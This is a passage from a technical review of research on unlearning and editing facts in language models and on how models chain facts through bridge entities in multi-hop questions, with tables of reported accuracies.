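A model can stop stating a fact but still hold the facts needed to deduce it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with an invented family in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. If a model forgets that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, but still states that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anybody can deduce the missing fact. The paper calls a fact deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from the remaining facts under a given set of rules.

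In this example, the model has to forget the target and either the marriage or Wyatt's father. Each of these pairs is a minimal set, because leaving out either member would make the fact recoverable. Wu and colleagues measure success in two ways, using whichever minimal set the method came closest to removing:

- recall = facts removed from the minimal set / all facts in the minimal set
- accuracy = facts kept outside the minimal set / all facts outside it

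Suppose the model knows ten facts and forgets only the target. Its recall is 1/2 and its accuracy is 8/8. If it also forgets the marriage and Camila's job, its recall rises to 2/2, but its accuracy falls to 7/8. Forgetting the marriage doesn't count as damage here, though a user might well have wanted the model to keep that fact.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They then tested four methods of removing 55 of the facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove a target fact alone with little loss of accuracy. Deep unlearning also requires that the target can't be deduced from the remaining facts using a set of 48 rules, and this could require removing more than ten facts. No method averaged at least 0.8 on both recall and accuracy for deep unlearning. The best result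 was gradient ascent on Llama-2 7B, which kept 77% of the other facts when recall was at least 0.8.

Most of the damage was to facts about other family relationships. When gradient ascent reached that level of recall in the two Llama models, accuracy was above 0.8 for biographical facts and about 0.6 for family facts. The family facts were both more closely connected to the target and more similar to it in type, so the experiment can't separate the effect of connection from that of similarity.

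#### Supporting facts from the real world

Strict rules miss facts that make another fact likely without proving it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, looked for this weaker kind of support in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they selected 200 real facts it had learned, taken from the YAGO3-10 knowledge base. After trying to remove these target facts, they asked the model about nearby facts and collected those it still classified as true with enough confidence. Chains of up to three such facts, leading from a target's subject to its object, formed a supporting subgraph.

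Another model, o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the subgraph supported the target. The unlearning score is the average relative fall in this rating, so a fall from 5 to 2 gives 0.6. Wei and colleagues calculated the score once from the model's confidence in the target alone and once from the whole subgraph. They also measured how often the model's answers about other nearby facts stayed the same. The table shows four of their 40 combinations of model, method and training set-up.

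| Model and method | Score, target alone | Score, with supporting facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO | 0.389 | 0.244 | 94.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, NegGrad+ | 0.956 | 0.904 | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SCRUB | 0.963 | 0.941 | 60.7% |

NegGrad+ and SCRUB both train on facts to keep as well as facts to forget. In most of the 40 combinations, the score fell by at least 20% once it included the supporting facts, and in more than half it fell by over 30%. Some of these percentages mean little because the method had barely removed the target. For example, one score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007.

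In one example, a model's confidence that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto fell sharply. Its confidence stayed fairly high that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. Together, these two facts make it plausible that the firm created Brookfield Place, but they don't prove it. The evaluator was also given the fact to look for, so the test is closer to checking a suspected fact than to discovering an unknown one. The evaluator's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 examples, although it sometimes missed chains of facts that the students found.

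The table also shows why it is difficult to remove a fact cleanly. NegGrad+ and SCRUB left little support for the target, but they changed many answers that should have stayed the same. The connections that spread damage to neighbouring facts can also preserve the target, because the neighbours that remain may be enough to reconstruct it. If the neighbours are lost too, the model has forgotten more than intended. GONE, the benchmark in the previous section, reduces this conflict because its retained facts are chosen so that the target is hard to infer from them.

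The conflict is more severe for some methods than for others. In the NPO run on Llama 3, only 6.3% of the original supporting facts survived, while 93.6% of the other nearby answers stayed the same. So unlearning can sometimes remove much of a fact's support while leaving most other nearby answers unchanged. Even in that run, though, the evaluator could often still infer the target to some degree.

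## Why multi-hop questions depend on the entity in the middle

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires two facts, (Dallas, state, Texas) and (Texas, capital, Austin). Texas is the bridge entity that links them, although it doesn't appear in the question. Many such chains of facts can pass through one entity, so losing the entity does more damage than losing one of its facts.

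### Counting the chains

Suppose a small knowledge base has three facts that place Dallas, Houston and El Paso in Texas, and five that give Texas's capital, governor, state bird, state flower and country. Any of the first three can be followed by any of the other five, so 3 × 5 = 15 two-hop chains pass through Texas. If each of the five objects has four facts of its own, another 5 × 4 = 20 two-hop chains start at Texas, such as the one from Texas to Austin to Austin's mayor.

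| What the model loses | Direct facts lost | Chains through Texas | Chains starting at Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact (Texas, capital, Austin) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| The representation of Texas | 5 | 15 | 20 |

A model that loses one fact therefore loses up to eight answers, and a model that loses the entity loses up to 40. In both cases, it could keep the three facts that lead to Texas. It might still say that Dallas is in Texas even if it could no longer use Texas to look anything up.

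These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the model answers every chain by way of Texas. It could instead have learned a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin, which would still work after the loss. But a model can't easily store a shortcut for every chain. If it knows 10,000 people and 20 events from the same birth year, it needs 10,020 facts to store the year of each, but 200,000 shortcuts to link every person to every event. The count also assumes that the model can follow each link in the direction the question needs, which the reversal curse often prevents.

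### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step when it completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To trace the steps, they built a more readable copy of the model, in which 30 million features replace the MLP neurons. In this copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that bypassed Texas also contributed.

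The trace describes the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" hardly changed the Texas features. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, since nothing in the prompt refers to California.

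This is strong evidence about one chain, but it doesn't show how often models work this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples from the successes.

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran similar replacements on a larger set of questions. For example, they replaced France with China while a model processed "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is", and checked whether it answered "Renminbi". Replacing the bridge changed the answer as intended in 85% of cases in Llama-3-8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the second relation, such as "official currency" with "capital", worked only 55% to 56% of the time.

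### How often models combine facts without a shortcut

A correct answer alone doesn't show that a model used the bridge entity. When asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "United States" because her name often appears near those words, without retrieving 1984.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test that makes shortcuts unlikely. They searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only the 7,232 questions whose first entity and answer never appeared in the same document. For each model, they also excluded questions it could answer with the first entity removed, and questions for which it couldn't supply one or both of the facts needed. Without writing out any steps, GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the remaining questions correctly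 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4%.

| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Year | 6,975 | 5.7% | 6.7% |

The low overall scores mostly reflect questions whose middle entity is a year, which make up 96% of the set. The models usually succeeded when the middle entity was a country, though that sample was much smaller. Yang and colleagues suggest that models see facts about countries together, or already combined, more often in training. The researchers could also decode the middle entity from Mistral 7B's vectors more often when it was a country.

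Models scored about three times as high on average on a similar set of questions built without excluding shortcuts. The models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. Within a family, though, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones.

The strongest evidence that shortcuts aren't always necessary comes from OLMo 7B. Because its training data is public, Yang and colleagues could check that the first entity and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. For 110 such chains, the model could recall both facts at some point in training, and it answered 13 of the two-hop questions correctly. In 12 of those 13 cases, it learned the separate facts before the combination.

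### When the second lookup comes too late

A model that answers without writing anything first has to look up both facts in one pass through its layers. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examined when each lookup happens in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

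They used Patchscopes, which inserts a vector from one prompt into a second prompt that leads the model to name and describe an entity. If the model then wrote "John Lennon", they counted the vector as containing him. At the last token of "Imagine", they found the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it later answered correctly. The test is lenient because they tried many combinations of layers, three times each, and needed only one success. It also can't show whether the model retrieved John Lennon because the prompt referred to the performer, or would have added him to the representation of "Imagine" anyway.

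The table shows the average layer at which Biran and colleagues could first decode the bridge at the song's name and the answer at the end of the prompt. In the failures, the model knew both facts separately.

| Model | Layers | Correct: bridge, answer | Failed: bridge, answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9, 13.5 | 11.9, 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1, 30.7 | 29.2, 35.9 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7, 16.9 | 7.4, 16.9 |
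| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4, 14.1 | 4.9, 13.6 |

The bridge entity appeared before the answer in every row. A database would use the same table for both lookups, but each layer of a transformer has its own weights. If only the early layers can retrieve the name of John Lennon's wife, and Lennon first appears in the middle layers, the model has already passed the layers it needs.

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with "back-patching". They took a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the model from there, which gave the model a second chance to use its early layers. This produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and the position.

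That figure counts a case as a success if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs, so some successes may be luck, and nobody could know the right pair in advance. The timing evidence is also mixed, since the bridge entity appeared later in failed cases than in successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

Models also fail for reasons other than lateness. Yao and colleagues sorted failures by whether the model could use the same bridge and second fact in any other chain. In Llama-3-8B, they found the bridge at the end of the prompt in 60% of failures where the model could, but only 18% where it couldn't. They suspect that when the bridge was present, its signal was too weak. Back-patching helped more in those cases, while copying the bridge from its original position to the end of the prompt usually helped more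 where the model never used the second fact in any chain.

### Facts that a model has never used in a chain

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, show how training can leave a fact out of reach of the second lookup. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. It saw every fact on its own, but saw only some of them combined in two-hop chains. They then tested it on new chains:

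| First fact | Second fact | Result on new chains |
|---|---|---|
| Used in chains during training | Used in chains | Perfect accuracy after long training |
| Seen only on its own | Used in chains | Clear improvement, later in training |
| Used in chains | Seen only on its own | Near chance |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance |

The model had formed a representation of the bridge entity by layer 5, so the first lookup wasn't the obstacle. As training went on, it got better at using a representation of the same entity taken from a different fact, so the bridge had become something like an identifier that didn't depend on how the model reached it.

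When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into a word. Training on single facts therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to look facts up. In a multi-hop question, the lower layers have to identify the middle entity first, which leaves the upper layers to look up the second fact. They can do this only if they learned that fact from other multi-hop examples.

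Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first gave the upper layers extra training on single facts, with the entity and relation supplied as internal vectors instead of words. This substantially improved the results for chains that had failed. The other gave the lower and upper four layers the same weights and ran the model twice, which made it generalise to all four kinds of chain. As in back-patching, the second pass gives the bridge access to the layers that store the facts, but the model is trained with this arrangement, so nobody has to choose the right pair of layers.

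The experiment used a tiny model and artificial data, although Zhang and colleagues report that the looped design also helps with real text. The result might explain why countries work so well as bridges. If chains of facts in ordinary text often include facts about countries, a model has many opportunities to learn those facts in its upper layers.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

Longer chains fit this two-stage picture less well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions with two to four links. For four-link questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, they could on average first decode the final answer at layer 4.2, at the end of the question, and the first bridge entity only at layer 5.6, at the name of the starting entity. The answer could not come before the bridge entity if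 each step depended on the one before.

They found no such inversion for two-link questions, where the bridge appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1, so their results don't contradict the Dallas experiment. They propose that early layers recall many possibly relevant entities at several positions at once, including some from the end of the chain, and that attention in later layers selects among them. On this view, an early candidate answer can influence the final choice before the model has worked through the links.

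The early answers may also be guesses from the wording. Liu and colleagues selected questions for which the model got both the answer and every separate fact right, but these may still include questions whose answer the model could guess from the last few words. They also warn that Patchscopes gives noisy results in early layers, though the inversion for four-link questions in Llama 3 remained after they filtered the output in two ways.

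### Why an edited fact fails in a chain

An edited fact can be the first or the second link in a chain. If somebody edits a model so that Dallas is in California, California becomes the bridge in the question about the state capital. If they instead make Houston the capital of Texas, Houston becomes the answer. Editing methods perform very differently in these two cases.

#### Edits in the wrong layer

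In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited facts at different layers of GPT-J using ROME, which writes a new value for the key of an entity's name. They tested 240 questions in which the edited fact came first and 359 in which it came second. The table also shows how often the model answered a direct question about the edited fact.

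| Layers edited | Edited fact first: direct | Edited fact first: two-hop | Edited fact second: direct | Edited fact second: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| Six layers, from 5 to 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

An early edit works better for the first link and a late edit for the second, as expected from the order of the lookups. The direct scores complicate the comparison, because late edits often failed even on direct questions that named the subject in slightly different words. Late edits still raised two-hop accuracy for second links from 3.9% to 10.0%, even though direct accuracy fell by more than half.

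The 3.9% probably has the same cause as the failure with Rome and the Colosseum. The question about Dallas doesn't mention Texas, and Texas may not appear in the model's vectors until after layer 5. The model then looks up the capital in later layers, which still hold the old fact.

The last row shows the study's proposed remedy, "redundant editing", which writes the same fact into six layers. It raised average accuracy across the two kinds of question from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of this gain came from questions in which the edited fact was second, while accuracy on the other kind fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

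But the model got much worse in other ways. On CounterFact, its score for related entities fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and its text became much more repetitive. Part of the gain may come from this damage. When the edited fact comes second in a chain, its new object is the correct answer, so a model that outputs that object too readily will get more of these questions right. In these chains, accuracy on the unedited first fact fell from 74.9% to 50.1%.

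#### Training and editing for chains

Yao and colleagues give the same explanation for why ROME and MEMIT, which edit early layers, did worse when the edited fact came later in the chain. They found that WISE, which edits late layers, did worse when the edited fact came first.

The editing method CaKE trains small additions to the weights in all layers, using exercises that require the new fact. For example, after an edit that makes somebody a citizen of Japan, one exercise states that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, then asks which page mentions the country of that person's citizenship. On one version of MQuAKE, Llama-3-8B answered 57.3% of multi-hop questions correctly after CaKE, compared with 17.6% after ROME and 27.6% after ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of additions to the weights. On the separate facts, CaKE and ROME were much closer, at 90.6% and 86.8%.

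Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, chose which parts of the model to train. They compared a direct question about which language is associated with the game studio Crytek with a question that refers to Crytek through its game *Crysis 2*. To answer the second question, the model used additional components in the middle and late layers, which an edit based on the direct question would miss.

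The MCircKE method traces the connections that matter for a two-hop prompt and trains only the parts of the model they involve. In GPT-2 Large, it scored 50.4% on multi-hop questions, compared with 35.0% for CaKE. In the larger GPT-J, its lead was only three points, 59.3% to 56.3%. MCircKE also needs a suitable chain to trace for each edit, but a user might ask about any chain that passes through the entity.

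Other methods also edit beyond the early layers. IFMET edits both early and late MLP layers. In Yao and colleagues' own reimplementation, it scored 23.2%, compared with 57.3% for CaKE. ACE, a more recent method, uses multi-hop prompts to find and edit what its developers call query and value neurons.

#### A word to say or an entity to use

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, questions what these scores measure. In a version of MQuAKE, the edited fact was the last hop in 241 of the 300 two-hop test cases for Qwen2.5-7B. In those cases, the correct answer was exactly the text the model had been trained to produce. Even with ordinary fine-tuning, three models answered 81% to 89% of such questions correctly.

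Shi therefore also tested each model on 213 questions in which the new object was only a bridge to the answer. For instance, after an edit that makes somebody a citizen of Japan, the model has to name the head of state of that person's country. Balesni, Korbak and Evans named the failure on such questions the "two-hop curse" in 2024. The first row below gives the unedited model's accuracy on the same chains with their original facts.

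| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

CaKE did no better than fine-tuning here, so its advantage on the full benchmark comes from questions that end in the edited object. Models trained with fine-tuning or CaKE gave the bridge entity itself in 25% to 56% of their errors, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state.

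Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to say "Japan", but doesn't produce a representation of Japan that the next lookup can use. To test this, Shi compared the vector h at the end of a phrase such as "the country she is a citizen of" with the unedited model's vector e for the new country:

distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

For example, if e is (3, 4), the vector (−1, 2) has a distance of (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80, while (3, 2) has a distance of 4/25 = 0.16. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, both methods moved the vector slightly further from the new entity, raising the median distance from 0.70 before the edit to 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE.

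Shi found stronger evidence by replacing the bridge's vector in the edited models with the unedited model's vector for the new entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edited models had answered 21% to 28% of the 213 questions correctly in fill-in-the-blank form, depending on which existing method had made the edit. The replacement raised accuracy to about 55% for every method, while inserting the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The edited models could therefore still look up the second fact once they had the right bridge.

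LEGIBLE, the method in the last row of the table, adds this distance to the fine-tuning objective. It trains the vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of [person's name]" to match the vector for the new country, while keeping the corresponding vectors for a few other people unchanged. The training includes no multi-hop questions. LEGIBLE scored 49% to 63% on RippleEdits questions where the new object is the bridge, compared with 29% to 31% for CaKE.

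LEGIBLE trains on phrases very similar to those in the test, but it did equally well on the 75% of questions that described the bridge in wording absent from its training data. The scoring matters more, because an answer counted as correct if it contained the right name, even alongside a wrong one. When Shi rejected answers that also named the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE's scores fell to 45–53%, though the unedited models' scores also fell, to 30–37%. LEGIBLE also damaged Qwen2.5-7B, which kept only 66% of its facts about other subjects of the same relation, though it kept even fewer, 39%, with CaKE.

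The same distinction may apply to facts that a model learned in its original training. When Shi retrained Qwen2.5-7B with LEGIBLE on first facts that it already knew, its accuracy on chains rose from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%. The model knew the facts in all three cases, so knowing a fact doesn't guarantee that a model can use it in a chain.

Shi's results for AlphaEdit help connect this explanation with the one about layers. Like ROME, AlphaEdit changes early MLP layers at the subject's name. The AlphaEdit and fine-tuning rows come from Shi's three models and the ROME row from GPT-J, so only the pattern is comparable.

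| Method | Edited fact first | Edited fact second |
|---|---|---|
| ROME at layer 5 | 28% | 4% |
| AlphaEdit | 46% to 53% | 2% to 12% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 81% to 89% |

AlphaEdit writes the fact where the model normally keeps facts about the subject, so the new object can serve as a bridge, and it does so better than after fine-tuning. But the edit takes effect only if the question contains the subject's name, so it almost always fails when the subject is the unstated bridge. Fine-tuning changes all the layers and fails much less often when the subject is unstated, but it mainly trains the model to produce the new answer.

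### Writing out the steps

Many of these difficulties disappear if the model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers. "Texas" is then part of the text, so the model processes it from the first layer, as it would if asked directly for the capital of Texas. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it wrote out its steps, and the type of bridge mattered much less. Biran and colleagues expect written steps to work far better than back-patching.

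A model that can name Japan but can't answer the whole question at once can write "Japan" down and then answer a separate question about it. This should also work for edited facts. Once the model writes "Texas", an edit to the capital of Texas can take effect in the question about Dallas, because the written name supplies the key whose value ROME changed.

The answer then depends on every written step being right. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get two steps right 81% of the time and four steps right 66% of the time. Yao and colleagues note that models still make inconsistent statements in their intermediate steps. An edit that causes its new object to appear in answers to other questions could also put a false statement into the chain, and later steps would build on it.

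Writing out the steps also doesn't help if an edit or unlearning has damaged the model's representation of Texas, because writing "Texas" leads the model back to the same damaged representation. The 15 chains through Texas would still fail, except any that the model can answer by a shortcut.
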